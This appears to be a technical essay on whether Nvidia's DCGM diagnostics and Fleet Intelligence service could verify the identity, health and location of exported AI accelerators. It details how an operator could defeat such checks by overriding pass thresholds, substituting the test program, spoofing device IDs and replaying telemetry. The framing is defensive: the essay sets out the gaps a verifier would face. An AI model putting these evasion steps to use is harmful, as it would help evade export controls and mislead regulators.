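# Accelerator diagnostics and burn-in benchmarks as attestation challenges

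## What a health test shows and what an attestation challenge must prove

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, H200 and B200, are the best-known examples. Each combines thousands of arithmetic units with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory in the same package, and high-speed links join many accelerators into a cluster. These chips fail, and one bad chip can spoil a job that runs on thousands, so data-centre operators test them often. They run diagnostics and put new or repaired machines under sustained load, which is called burn-in.

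The United States and its allies restrict exports of the most powerful accelerators, but smugglers move them anyway. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under the controls and lists location checks among the functions that chip designers could add. US legislators took up the idea in the Chip Security Act. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) describes the usual method. A server at a known place exchanges a short signal with the chip and times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, because otherwise any computer near the server could answer in its place.

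Much of the security of such a scheme depends on that signature, which shows less about a chip than one might expect. Diagnostics and burn-in tests might supply the missing evidence, if someone can turn them into tasks that only the real chip can finish in time.

### How an Nvidia GPU identifies itself

Nvidia's GPUs already produce signed evidence, called attestation, of what they are and what firmware they run. Nvidia introduced it for confidential computing, which shields a cloud customer's code and data from the cloud provider. Nvidia publishes only an outline of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest on H100s by intercepting the exchanges between Nvidia's software and the chip.

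During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret called the Device Identity Key into fuses on the silicon. It differs from chip to chip, and nobody can change it afterwards. Evidence from Gu and colleagues indicates that only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. Each time the GPU starts in this mode, it combines the secret with hashes of its firmware (short digests that change if the firmware changes at all) and derives a second key pair from the result. The private half of that pair is the device key, which signs the reports.

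The verifier, the party who wants the evidence, first generates a nonce, a random value used only once, so that nobody can send back an old report. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's outline of the sequence starts with this step, and Nvidia's attestation software has a separate error code for evidence with the wrong nonce. The verifier then collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU and vouch for the attestation key and the identity key. The other three come from Nvidia's driver and lead up to Nvidia's root certificate. Since someone may have tampered with the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate it supplies with its own copy. The verifier checks every signature in the chain and queries an Nvidia service to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. According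 to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a certificate's status can be valid, expired, invalid or revoked.

The verifier then checks the report itself, which holds 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or of a configuration. It downloads reference files of permitted values from Nvidia and compares the records with them one by one. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the aim as evidence that the hardware "is what it claims to be", with the correct firmware and configuration.

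### What a valid signature leaves open

Every item in this procedure is a certificate, a signature or a hash, so the verifier never learns how fast the GPU multiplies matrices or how much of its memory works.

A card that is useless for AI work could go on signing attestation reports for years, depending on where its fault lies. Producing a report requires the card's security processors and some working memory, since Gu and colleagues found that the start-up sequence copies a firmware image into the GPU's own memory. The sequence does not use the great majority of the arithmetic units, the rest of the HBM or the links to other GPUs. The card signs only for itself, so its reports cannot stand in for those of a smuggled chip, but they could mislead anyone counting accelerators. A provider could rent out capacity that does not exist, or an owner could declare a stock of working chips that is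 partly scrap.

Key extraction is more serious. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as outside what Nvidia's design covers. Many people accept this because, as Gu and colleagues explain, an attacker would have to open a dense, multi-layer package and would probably ruin the silicon. That gives a cloud customer some reassurance, but it is less reassuring when the attacker owns the chips, has as much time as he likes and can afford to ruin several. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that could extract a key, though they do not report a key taken from an Nvidia GPU. Researchers have, however, repeatedly broken the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors, which made similar promises, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on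 GPUs for AI Governance*.

Once extracted, the Device Identity Key can be used on any hardware. A forger who holds it could issue a new attestation certificate, copy the expected hashes from the reference files that verifiers download, and sign a report that passes every check above. Revocation would help only after Nvidia learned of the theft. Tee and Happel describe how a chip's owner could use this to evade location checks, by shipping the real chip abroad and leaving a decoy that passes for it.

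How much of this a regulator needs to worry about depends on who might cheat. IAPS distinguishes companies that spend little on cheating and fear being caught, companies that will invest in cheating but want to stay hidden, and states that do not mind being caught. Basic measures will probably be enough for the first group. For the other two, IAPS wants the scheme itself to be secure, and a signature alone is weak evidence in those cases.

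### Adding work to the signature

One remedy is to require a computation along with the signature. The verifier sends a fresh computation, called a challenge workload, and allows just enough time for a healthy chip of the claimed model to finish it. The prover, whose chip is under test, must return the right answer within that time. A small computer with a stolen key can sign, but it cannot multiply matrices as fast as an H100. SAGE, a 2023 research system, had already used timed computation to establish trust in a GPU without changing its hardware.

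In Monfared and colleagues' version of the exchange, the verifier sends the GPU a random number and a timestamp. The GPU expands them into two large pseudorandom matrices and carries out a set number of matrix multiplications. General matrix multiplication (GEMM) makes up over 90 percent of the floating-point work in large language models, according to the studies they cite, and modern GPUs have special circuits for it. The GPU returns a hash of the result, and the verifier checks the hash and how long the GPU took.

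One round could go wrong by chance, so the verifier repeats the exchange. Let *R* be the number of rounds with a correct answer and *S* the total time they took, after subtracting network delay. The verifier accepts if *S/R* ≤ 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. The rule ignores rounds with a wrong answer, so a verifier who suspects cheating would have to count those separately. Monfared and colleagues want to know whether a GPU is busy, and they present their measurements as indicators, not proof. A test of identity needs the same parts but must withstand more determined cheating.

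### The owner's test and the verifier's test

Operators already have software that puts heavy load on a GPU and accept its overhead, which makes it attractive to reuse for attestation. The obvious candidate is Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which monitors the company's data-centre GPUs and runs diagnostics on them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service also shows health readings beside a signed identity.

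An owner who runs a diagnostic on his own machine can believe a pass, because he wants the truth and controls the operating system, the driver and the test program. A remote verifier gets the same result from a machine that the prover controls. Monfared and colleagues point out that even on an H100, a privileged user of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device. A log of passes is therefore no more reliable than the prover's own claim that the machine passed.

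Health tests and attestation challenges also need different designs. An owner wants a diagnostic that does the same thing every time so that he can compare results from month to month, but that predictability also lets a cheat prepare. The owner can set the pass threshold, the lowest performance that still counts as a pass, well below the chip's best so that a healthy machine doesn't fail because the room is warm. A cheaper chip might clear the same threshold, which is a problem for a verifier but not for an owner who knows what he bought. When a diagnostic misses a fault, a job eventually crashes and the owner finds out, whereas a decoy that passes a challenge may leave no trace.

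### Seven requirements

A diagnostic or benchmark can serve as an attestation challenge to the extent that it meets the following conditions.

1. Fresh input. The task must depend on a value that the prover could not know in advance. Tee and Happel explain the danger for a chip that always gives the same response: the owner records it once, moves the chip and replays the recording. The range of possible values must also be too large for anyone to work through beforehand. It is not enough to attach a nonce to the result of a fixed computation, because the prover can store the result and add the nonce when it arrives. The random value has to shape the computation itself.

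2. An answer that is cheap to check. A verifier who must repeat all the work needs as many accelerators as the prover. Matrix multiplication offers a way out, which Monfared and colleagues mention: the verifier tests random combinations of rows and columns. To check whether *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For matrices with 30,000 rows and columns, this takes about 2.7 billion multiplications, against 27 trillion for the product itself. In exact arithmetic a wrong answer survives each such test at most half the time, so twenty tests bring the risk below one in a million. The drawback is that the prover must send the whole matrix, 3.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A hash is tiny, but then the verifier must already know the right answer. GPUs also round their results, and a check of ordinary floating-point work has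 to allow for that.

3. A speed that only the claimed model reaches. The time limit has to fall between the slowest healthy chip of that model and the fastest substitute. Substitutes include a weaker GPU with better code, an overclocked one, or several cheap GPUs that split the task among them. A newer and faster model will also beat the limit, so speed alone shows that the prover has at least the claimed performance at hand. It does not single out the model.

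4. Load on the whole chip. The task must occupy the compute units, fill the memory, use the memory's full bandwidth and send data over the links to other GPUs. Any part that stays idle is a part that a decoy can do without. A small matrix multiplication that fits in the chip's caches would pass on a card with most of its HBM dead. This is why Monfared and colleagues add a separate test of memory, which tells data in the GPU's own memory from data that it must fetch from outside.

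5. An answer that the device key ties to the chip. Without this link, one good GPU could do the work for a hundred registered identities. Nvidia's attestation report offers a possible hook in its nonce: the verifier could insist on a second report whose nonce is a hash of the first nonce and the answer. Even so, such a report would show only that the holder of the key had the answer when the GPU signed. It would not show that the same GPU computed it. Tee and Happel go further and replace the key with a fingerprint, a pattern of tiny timing differences that arises in manufacture and that, they hope, nobody can imitate quickly enough without the chip.

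6. Healthy chips pass reliably. Temperature, clock speed and other work on the machine all affect speed. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 chips a day and one healthy chip in a thousand fails: that makes ten false alarms every day, each of them a possible accusation of smuggling. IAPS met a version of this problem in location checks. If the verifier assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, no cheat can beat the limit, but real networks are slower, and IAPS expects that chips in the right place might fail more than half the time. The stricter a verifier is about the third requirement, the harder this one becomes.

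7. A bearable cost to the operator. A minute of testing per day takes up 0.07 percent of a GPU's time, which sounds harmless until one adds the work of stopping a large job and starting it again. Electricity and heat count as well. Monfared and colleagues concede that the memory-heavy version of their test brings considerable overhead in both. A thorough test under the fourth requirement will usually cost more here.

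A chip can meet all seven requirements and still be in the wrong country. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes the relay problem, in which a machine forwards the challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and passes the reply back as its own. A round trip to a site 2,000 kilometres away adds about 20 milliseconds in fibre, which is easy to hide in a task that runs for several seconds, so a performance test alone gives no evidence of where the work took place.

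## Nvidia's DCGM diagnostics as a challenge workload

A server's administrator can start the DCGM diagnostics with one command that specifies a level from 1 to 4. Each level runs all the tests in the levels below it and adds longer ones. Nvidia's *DCGM Diagnostics* recommends level 1 before a machine accepts work, level 2 after a job has failed, and levels 3 and 4 for finding the cause of a fault. The table gives Nvidia's stated upper limits for servers with Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

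| Level | Tests it adds | Time limit, 4 GPUs | Time limit, 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | software | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 2 | pcie, memory, memory_bandwidth | 2.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| 3 | diagnostic, targeted_stress, targeted_power, nvbandwidth, nccl_tests | 10 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 4 | memtest, pulse_test | 45 minutes | 2.25 hours |

The levels change from release to release, which is awkward for a verifier who wants everyone to run the same test. The version 3.1 edition of Nvidia's *DCGM Diagnostics* gave run times of two minutes for level 2 and thirty for level 3. According to its *DCGM Release Notes*, Nvidia also stopped running one stress test by default at levels 3 and 4. Nvidia's current guide, *Diagnostics*, says that the content of a level depends on the release, the hardware, the installed libraries and the user's privileges. A verifier would therefore have to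 specify a version and a list of tests rather than just ask for "a level 3 pass".

Even for an owner, a pass covers only the checks in that test. Nvidia's *Diagnostic Plugins* states that a pass "is not a general statement that the GPU is healthy". Dell's support article *PowerEdge* recommends level 4 for the most thorough results and estimates that it takes about an hour and a half. The article warns that the diagnostic can still miss faults that appear only under particular workloads or after a long run.

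### What the tests compute

Level 1 checks for missing libraries, blocked device files, conflicting programs and memory pages that the driver is about to retire. It involves no heavy computation, so a card that barely works could pass it, and it has no value as a challenge.

The pcie test at level 2 copies data between the server's main memory and each GPU, and between pairs of GPUs. It uses PCIe, the standard connection for cards in a server, or NVLink, Nvidia's faster link between GPUs, where the machine has it. The test measures bandwidth and delay, but by default it accepts any bandwidth and any delay up to 100,000 microseconds. The delays in Nvidia's sample output are around one microsecond. Unless someone sets stricter limits, a card will fail only for more basic faults, such as a broken connection or too many retransmissions.

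Level 2 also includes two tests of the GPU's own memory. Nvidia's *GPU Memory Plugin* describes the one that looks for corrupted data. It fills three quarters of the memory with a pattern, reads it back and compares, repeating this for five patterns: all zeros, alternating ones and zeros in both orders, all ones, and zeros again. This is a sensible way to find bad memory cells, but it does little to show that the memory exists. The patterns are fixed and public, so a program that imitated a GPU could return the right values without storing anything. The test also fills a share of whatever memory the card has, so a 40 GB card passes by filling 30 GB.

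The memory_bandwidth test measures memory speed using the "triad" operation from STREAM, a long-established memory benchmark. For three long arrays *a*, *b* and *c* and a constant *q*, the GPU computes *a* = *b* + *qc*, reading two numbers and writing one for each element. Nvidia's *Memory Bandwidth Plugin* caps the three arrays at 756 megabytes in total, so the test uses only about one percent of the memory on an 80 GB H100.

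Most of the heavy arithmetic comes at level 3. The "diagnostic" test multiplies large matrices, by default alternating among 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit numbers where the GPU supports them. At the same time, it writes values to addresses throughout the GPU's memory and checks that they read back correctly. Nvidia's *Diagnostic Plugin* gives a default length of three minutes. The test fails if a result differs from the expected value, if an invalid number appears, or if the GPU reports a serious error or overheats. Low speed does not cause a failure under the default settings.

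The targeted_stress test does depend on speed. For 30 seconds it queues matrix multiplications continuously, and it must achieve at least 95 percent of a target rate. According to Nvidia's *Targeted Stress Plugin*, the software adjusts the load to hold the GPU at that target. The targeted_power test also multiplies matrices, spending two minutes trying to bring the GPU close to its rated power, and passes if the GPU reaches 75 percent of the target. Power is weak evidence of identity because it shows that a board can draw current and shed heat, but not what it computes.

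The remaining level 3 tests cover data movement. The nccl_tests run Nvidia's library for exchanging data among many GPUs, and nvbandwidth measures copies over the links. Nvidia lists three causes of failure for nvbandwidth, none of which is a slow link: a missing program, a GPU whose memory is already busy, and an error during the run. Both tests stay within one server, so neither covers the network that connects the servers in a cluster.

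Level 4 adds endurance tests. Nvidia's *Memtest Diagnostic* offers eleven memory tests, two of which alternate for ten minutes by default. One uses a small block of random data and its inverse to test the rest of memory. The other writes a random pattern and then its inverse over the whole area under test, a thousand times for each pattern, at close to the memory's maximum bandwidth. An optional test fills the memory, waits a minute and checks for bits that have changed. The pulse test makes the GPU's power demand rise and fall sharply to strain the power supply. Hopper GPUs have 23 pulse patterns that run for a minute each, so a full pass takes 23 minutes before any overhead.

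The suite exercises more of the chip than any single benchmark would, but it tests most parts one at a time. The diagnostic test does load compute and memory together, and since version 3.2.3 the pcie test has included a part that multiplies matrices while GPUs copy data to one another. Each of the other tests concentrates on one component. Testing components separately has little downside for an owner and makes faults easier to locate. However, a cheat could send the compute test to one device and the memory test to another, and neither device would have to be a complete accelerator. To meet the requirement of loading the whole chip, a challenge would need a single task that fails if any part is missing.

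### The pass mark for an H100

The thresholds determine whether a test can tell one GPU model from another. Nvidia's sample configuration for the 80 GB PCIe version of the H100 sets target_stress to 15375 GFLOPS (15.4 trillion floating-point operations per second), minimum_bandwidth to 1230000 MB/s (1.23 terabytes per second), target_power to 350 watts and the starting matrix size to 8192. The units come from the descriptions of the individual tests. The sample turns off double precision for the compute test, so the target_stress figure refers to single precision (32-bit numbers).

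Nvidia rates the same card at about 51 TFLOPS in single precision and 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, with a power limit of 350 watts. The table lists these peaks beside the lowest results that would pass.

| Test | Lowest passing result | Rated peak of the H100 PCIe | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| targeted_stress | 14.6 TFLOPS | 51 TFLOPS | 29% |
| memory_bandwidth | 1.23 TB/s | 2 TB/s | just over 60% |
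| targeted_power | 262.5 W | 350 W | 75% |

No real workload reaches the rated peak, so the gap is a little smaller than it looks. Even so, an H100 that had lost half its compute speed would pass targeted_stress, as would many cards that are not H100s.

The A100, the generation before the H100, has a peak of 19.5 TFLOPS in single precision. The compute floor is only three quarters of that, and large matrix multiplications usually come close to a GPU's peak, so an A100 should reach it. Its memory bandwidth is also above the floor, ranging from about 1.6 terabytes per second on the 40 GB model to about 2 on the fastest 80 GB model. The 400-watt server version would therefore probably pass all three tests as an H100. The 40 GB PCIe card would fail the power test because its limit is 250 watts. The newer H200, with 67 TFLOPS and 4.8 terabytes per second, would pass easily.

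Some cheaper cards would do well too. The L40S, a data-centre card without HBM, has about 92 TFLOPS in single precision, far more than the H100 PCIe, but its memory bandwidth is only about 0.9 terabytes per second, so it would fail the bandwidth test. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has about 105 TFLOPS and 1.8 terabytes per second and would meet both minimums. Nvidia supports only level 1 on gaming cards unless it states otherwise, so the standard tool would probably refuse to run the heavier tests on the 5090. A cheat could get around this software restriction by running the same arithmetic in another program.

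None of this is a flaw in a health test, since the owner knows which cards they bought. A verifier does not know which cards are being tested, and could not identify them from the measured rate, because targeted_stress adjusts the load towards a target rate. The test might therefore report about 15 TFLOPS for both an H100 and an A100.

A verifier could raise the single-precision target to 38 TFLOPS, which would exclude every A100 and still be about a quarter below the H100's peak. It would not exclude the L40S or the RTX 5090. A double-precision test would separate those cards from the H100 much better. The H100 PCIe reaches about 26 TFLOPS in double precision, the A100 about 10, and the RTX 5090 less than 2, because Nvidia gives its gaming cards very little double-precision hardware. A double-precision floor of 20 TFLOPS would rule out any single A100, L40S or RTX 5090, although three A100s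 sharing the work could still reach it.

A double-precision test would be good for identifying the card but poor for checking that the parts that matter for AI are working, because AI workloads mostly use 16-bit or smaller numbers. Nvidia's GPUs have separate circuits, called tensor cores, for low-precision arithmetic. The diagnostic test has a setting that tells the software to use tensor cores wherever possible, but Nvidia leaves it off by default on GPUs older than the Blackwell generation. A proper challenge would probably have to measure several precisions and set a minimum for each.

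### Who controls the result

A verifier cannot solve the problem of weak thresholds by setting better ones, because the operator can override them. Nvidia's *Diagnostic Configuration File* lists four sources for a value. The default inside the test program has the lowest priority. Next is a file that Nvidia supplies with each release, which contains figures for each product and can differ from the printed sample. The operator can override that file with his own, and a value on the command line overrides everything else. One of Nvidia's example commands sets the target for targeted_stress to 200 GFLOPS. A GPU would then pass at 190 GFLOPS, about 1/77 of the floor in the H100 sample.

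DCGM lets an operator turn off individual tests, disregard particular error codes, and choose which causes of reduced clock speed to ignore. Operators have good reasons to want this flexibility. They also build their own tools on top of DCGM. Facebook Research, for example, publishes a health checker that runs the DCGM diagnostic and can exclude whole categories of test. It returns "OK" both when every test has passed and when someone has switched the check off. This helps a company that needs to disable a faulty check quickly, but an outside verifier who saw only the "OK" could not tell which had happened.

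DCGM also relies on the host to identify the GPU model, which is what a verifier most wants to establish. It finds the thresholds by looking up the GPU's PCI device ID in the file, and doesn't use the product name. The ID is a short code that identifies the model to the rest of the computer, and for the 80 GB H100 PCIe it is 2331. If the host reports the code for a weaker model, DCGM will apply that model's thresholds, and the report will show a pass.

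The diagnostic test can also compare GPUs with each other instead of with fixed thresholds, checking whether any GPU in the machine falls short of the average by more than a set amount in compute rate, clock speed or power. Nvidia turns this comparison off by default and describes it as "not an absolute performance guarantee". It can find one bad card among good ones, but a server full of equally slow cards would pass.

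Comparing each card with the server's average can also miss slow cards when only some are slow, because they pull down the average. If an operator sets the tolerance to 20 percent on a server with eight GPUs, and three of them run at 70 percent of normal speed, the average is 88.75 percent of normal. The floor is 80 percent of that, or 71 percent, so the three slow cards fail. If four cards run at that speed, the average falls to 85 percent and the floor to 68 percent, and all eight cards pass.

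Nvidia's *DCGM Release Notes* for version 1.6, an early release, describe a trial "training" mode that ran the diagnostic several times on the operator's own machines and derived the pass criteria from the results. This saves work for an owner with a stable system, but a fleet of decoys would pass because the criteria would be based on the decoys' own results.

The programs that produce the result all run on the prover's server, even if a verifier starts the diagnostic remotely. The diagnostic command passes the request to a background service called the host engine, which can be on another machine. The host engine starts the test program, which loads each test as a separate module, runs it and reports back.

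Tampering with the diagnostics would take little skill. The host engine finds the test program's folder by reading an environment variable, a setting that the administrator controls. A cheat could put a different program there and have it report a pass without running any tests. The command also has an option, which Nvidia reserves for its own testing, to run diagnostics on a list of fake GPUs. The cheat could also leave DCGM alone and type the report by hand.

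A DCGM report does not show which physical GPU ran the test, so a prover could run the test on a good machine and submit the result for a bad one. Nvidia's sample machine-readable output contains the test name, the measured bandwidths and delays, and the word "Pass". It identifies the GPU only as number 0 in that server. The text version also includes the DCGM version, the driver version and the device ID, but the device ID is the same for every card of that model. Neither version contains a nonce or a signature. DCGM can also write an encrypted log for Nvidia's support staff, but software on the host writes that log, so encryption would not prevent the same substitution.

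### Making a challenge out of the tests

Much of DCGM would still be useful to a verifier. Nvidia has already worked out which loads push its GPUs hard. It chose the matrix sizes for the power test by experiment and used oscilloscopes to confirm that the default pulse patterns produce the worst power swings. The software monitors temperature and memory errors during the tests. Operators already run it on expensive machines, so they have little reason to fear that it will damage their hardware. A regulator who proposed an entirely new stress program would first have to convince them that it was safe.

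The tests lack the parts of a challenge that involve another party, starting with fresh input. None of the settings that Nvidia documents for the diagnostic or targeted_stress tests lets a caller supply a matrix or a random seed to generate one. Memtest uses random patterns, but the program generates them on the prover's machine, so the prover could choose them. Memtest may let a caller supply the pattern, since Nvidia mentions a "pattern" setting for it, but the table of parameters does not explain what the setting does.

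The second missing part is an answer that the verifier can check. The diagnostic test compares its results with expected values on the prover's computer and then discards them, so the verifier receives only one word. If DCGM reported the matrix product, the verifier could check it with the random test for matrix multiplication, which takes little compute. If it reported a hash of the product, the verifier could compare that with the hash from a trusted GPU. DCGM also reports no time that the verifier could trust, since the host measures its own speed.

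The diagnostics' results are also not tied to the device key. Nvidia makes both the attestation software and the diagnostics, so it could connect them more easily than anyone else. A diagnostic could take its seed from the verifier and pass a hash of the product to the attestation software, which would use it as the nonce of a second report. As with any answer tied to the key this way, another GPU could still have done the arithmetic, because the host carries the data between the two programs. Preventing this would probably require changes to the GPU's firmware.

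Such a test would load the chip as DCGM does today but share little else with it. The verifier would have to apply its own, much higher thresholds and ignore the "Pass" that DCGM prints. Operators would notice little difference, which might make the change easier to accept.

### False alarms and time

DCGM's record also gives some idea of how often a genuine card might fail for harmless reasons. The following cases don't include failure rates, but they show how varied the causes are.

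Dell's *PowerEdge* notice on its T360 and R360 servers explains that Nvidia's A2 card can fail the targeted_power test in them because Dell deliberately limits the card's power to suit the supply available in those machines. The card is genuine and healthy, but it will fail every time because the test's thresholds depend on the GPU model and not on the server. A regulator would need a list of exceptions, and a cheat could falsely claim any of them.

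A software update can change the result of a DCGM diagnostic. In *Working with GPUs*, an administrator writing as vineethac (2026) reports that several eight-GPU servers began to fail level 3 consistently after a routine upgrade of their management firmware. The tests reported overheating, with some GPUs above a limit of 87 degrees, but the administrator found no fault in the GPUs. An attestation scheme that used this test would have put all of these honest servers under suspicion on the same day.

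Some false alarms came from DCGM itself. Nvidia fixed a problem in version 3.3.6 that could make the pulse test report faults on healthy GPUs. An earlier release fixed an error that caused DCGM to report one GPU's failure against every GPU in the server. A failed result can also mean that the test could not run, perhaps because a library was missing. Nvidia advises users to check the error code to distinguish this from a GPU fault.

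According to Nvidia's *Pulse Test Diagnostic*, the overall result in DCGM 4.6 can also be "pass" or "skip" when the pulse workload has reported an error. An administrator can look at the detailed message, but an automatic check that read only the overall result would accept the card.

Time is another obstacle. Nvidia warns that the longer levels can disturb other work on the machine and tells administrators to clear applications off the GPUs first. A daily run of level 3 on an eight-GPU server would take up to 2.4 percent of the day, not counting the time needed to stop and restart a training job. Few operators would accept that for an outside party's benefit.

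DCGM spends most of this time looking for faults that a verifier may not care about. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations, which an H100 PCIe could do in about 20 milliseconds at its single-precision peak. Writing once to all 80 GB of its memory would take about 65 milliseconds at the minimum bandwidth in the sample configuration. The tests last for minutes because a chip has to heat up and some faults appear only once in many repetitions. A challenge built from the same loads could catch a weak substitute in seconds, but it would miss many of the intermittent faults that operators run DCGM to find.

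## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence: health readings beside a signed identity

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's cloud service that collects DCGM readings from many servers and shows them beside a signed statement of each GPU's identity. Owners, operators and tenants of Nvidia data-centre GPUs can use it for free. It is the closest thing in general use to a health tool that also serves attestation.

Customers install a small program, the agent, on each server. It builds on GPUd, an open-source GPU monitor from Lepton AI, according to Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026). Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what data it collects.

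### From the GPU to Nvidia's servers

Nvidia's *Usage* describes how an administrator enrols a server with one command and a token from Nvidia's website. The agent checks for a supported GPU, a recent driver, a working copy of DCGM and Nvidia's attestation tool, although the administrator can force enrolment if a check fails. The agent exchanges the token for a second credential and stores it with three Nvidia addresses, one each for metrics, logs and nonces. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the server appears on the customer's dashboard within one to five minutes.

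From then on the agent sends two kinds of information. The first is health data. Nvidia's *Architecture* traces it from the GPU through the driver and Nvidia's management library to DCGM, where the agent collects it. The readings include power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and Xid events, the error codes that the driver logs. The agent adds information about the server's processor, disks and network, checks whether each component is healthy, and sends the readings and results to Nvidia. Nvidia's service then compares them with the machine's history and recommends repairs.

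The second kind is attestation evidence. The agent requests a signed record of firmware and configuration from the GPU. A sample in Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation tool shows a driver version, a block of evidence and a certificate for each GPU. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, the agent sends these to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, a separate cloud service that checks them against the reference values and returns a signed result. Fleet Intelligence receives a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it.

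The dashboard shows each server's health readings and signed identity on one page. The underlying record stores the health status and the result of the integrity check in separate fields. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* lists health values from "Healthy" to "Unhealthy" and integrity values from "Verified" to "Unverified". A server can therefore be verified and unhealthy, which is sensible because a genuine GPU can be faulty.

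### Reading counters and signing reports

When Nvidia announced that the service was generally available, it mentioned "periodic health checks" without listing them. In DCGM, a health check could be anything from reading an error counter to running a half-hour stress test.

Nvidia's other documents suggest that the health readings come from the counters. In *Architecture*, the agent repeatedly finds components, collects readings, judges them and publishes the results, and no step starts a computation on the GPU. Nvidia says that the agent performs "read-only operations" and uses less than one percent of the server's processor time. A customer can order a health scan by hand, but it returns immediately. The heavier DCGM tests take minutes and need a GPU that is free of other work, whereas the agent is meant to run day and night beside customers' jobs. In the documented design, the only work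 that the agent requests from the GPU is an attestation report, so neither Nvidia nor an auditor can use it to send a matrix multiplication and time the answer. This could change, since Nvidia says that it will add health checks over time.

The GPU's signature does not cover the health readings either. The attestation results in Nvidia's record state whether the nonce matched, whether the signature was valid, which hardware model and firmware version the GPU has, and whether its certificates are in order. They do not include temperature, power, error counts or speed. Those readings are sent to a different address, with a credential that shows the sender has access to the customer's account. The credential is stored on the server, where an administrator can copy it.

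Customers can also download an inventory of their GPUs as a file that Nvidia signs with its own key. Nvidia's *CLI guide* explains how to verify this signature, which could be misleading. It shows that the file came from Nvidia and that nobody has altered it since, but a serial number that the host made up would still appear in a file with a valid signature. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists the file's contents, which include serial numbers, location and the result of the integrity check, but no health readings.

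Suppose a server reports eight GPUs, each 95 percent busy and drawing 650 watts. A short script can send the same numbers, and the published source code shows the exact format. A dishonest operator could also record a week of readings from a genuine server and resend them under other serial numbers. Nvidia sees many fleets and might notice exact copies, but small random changes would hide them. The readings are therefore only the host's claim about its GPUs. A correct answer to a timed challenge would be evidence, because a script could not invent it.

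### Older chips and the question of location

The service gives health readings for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre GPUs, but offers attestation only for the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips such as the H100 can sign attestation reports when they run in confidential-computing mode, so the limit comes from the service rather than the hardware. Most operators probably leave that mode off, which may be why Nvidia excluded Hopper.

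For an H100 or H200, the inventory entry therefore depends on identifiers that the host passes on. This matters because smugglers have moved many of these older chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, that identified $13.4 million worth of A100s, H100s and GPUs with the AD102 chip on trade routes in the region between 2022 and 2025.

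Nvidia's record for each server contains three kinds of location information. The first is the "compute zone", a label that the customer enters at enrolment or assigns on the dashboard. The second is the server's public internet address, which a cheat can disguise by routing traffic through another country. The third is a city, country and coordinates, but Nvidia's documents do not explain how the service obtains them.

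According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, Reuters' sources said in December 2025 that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to locate GPUs, and that it would draw on the GPUs' confidential-computing features. If the service times a signed reply from the GPU, its precision depends on how consistent the GPU's signing time is. Each extra millisecond in the round trip allows for another 100 kilometres of fibre between the GPU and the server, so if the signing time varied by 20 milliseconds, the uncertainty would be 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Singapore to the Chinese island of Hainan.

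### How the service became compulsory for some

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an opt-in service that customers would install themselves and that could not change a GPU's settings. It added that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. The service became generally available in May 2026, after Nvidia had tried it with cloud companies including Lambda and IREN.

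In November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which Nvidia could withhold from providers that did not enrol. Enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol.

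At the time, Nvidia faced growing pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under US criminal investigation for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs.

On 30 November, the day before Huang met members of Congress behind closed doors, Nvidia went further. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence to show the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, will carry out the audits. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery.

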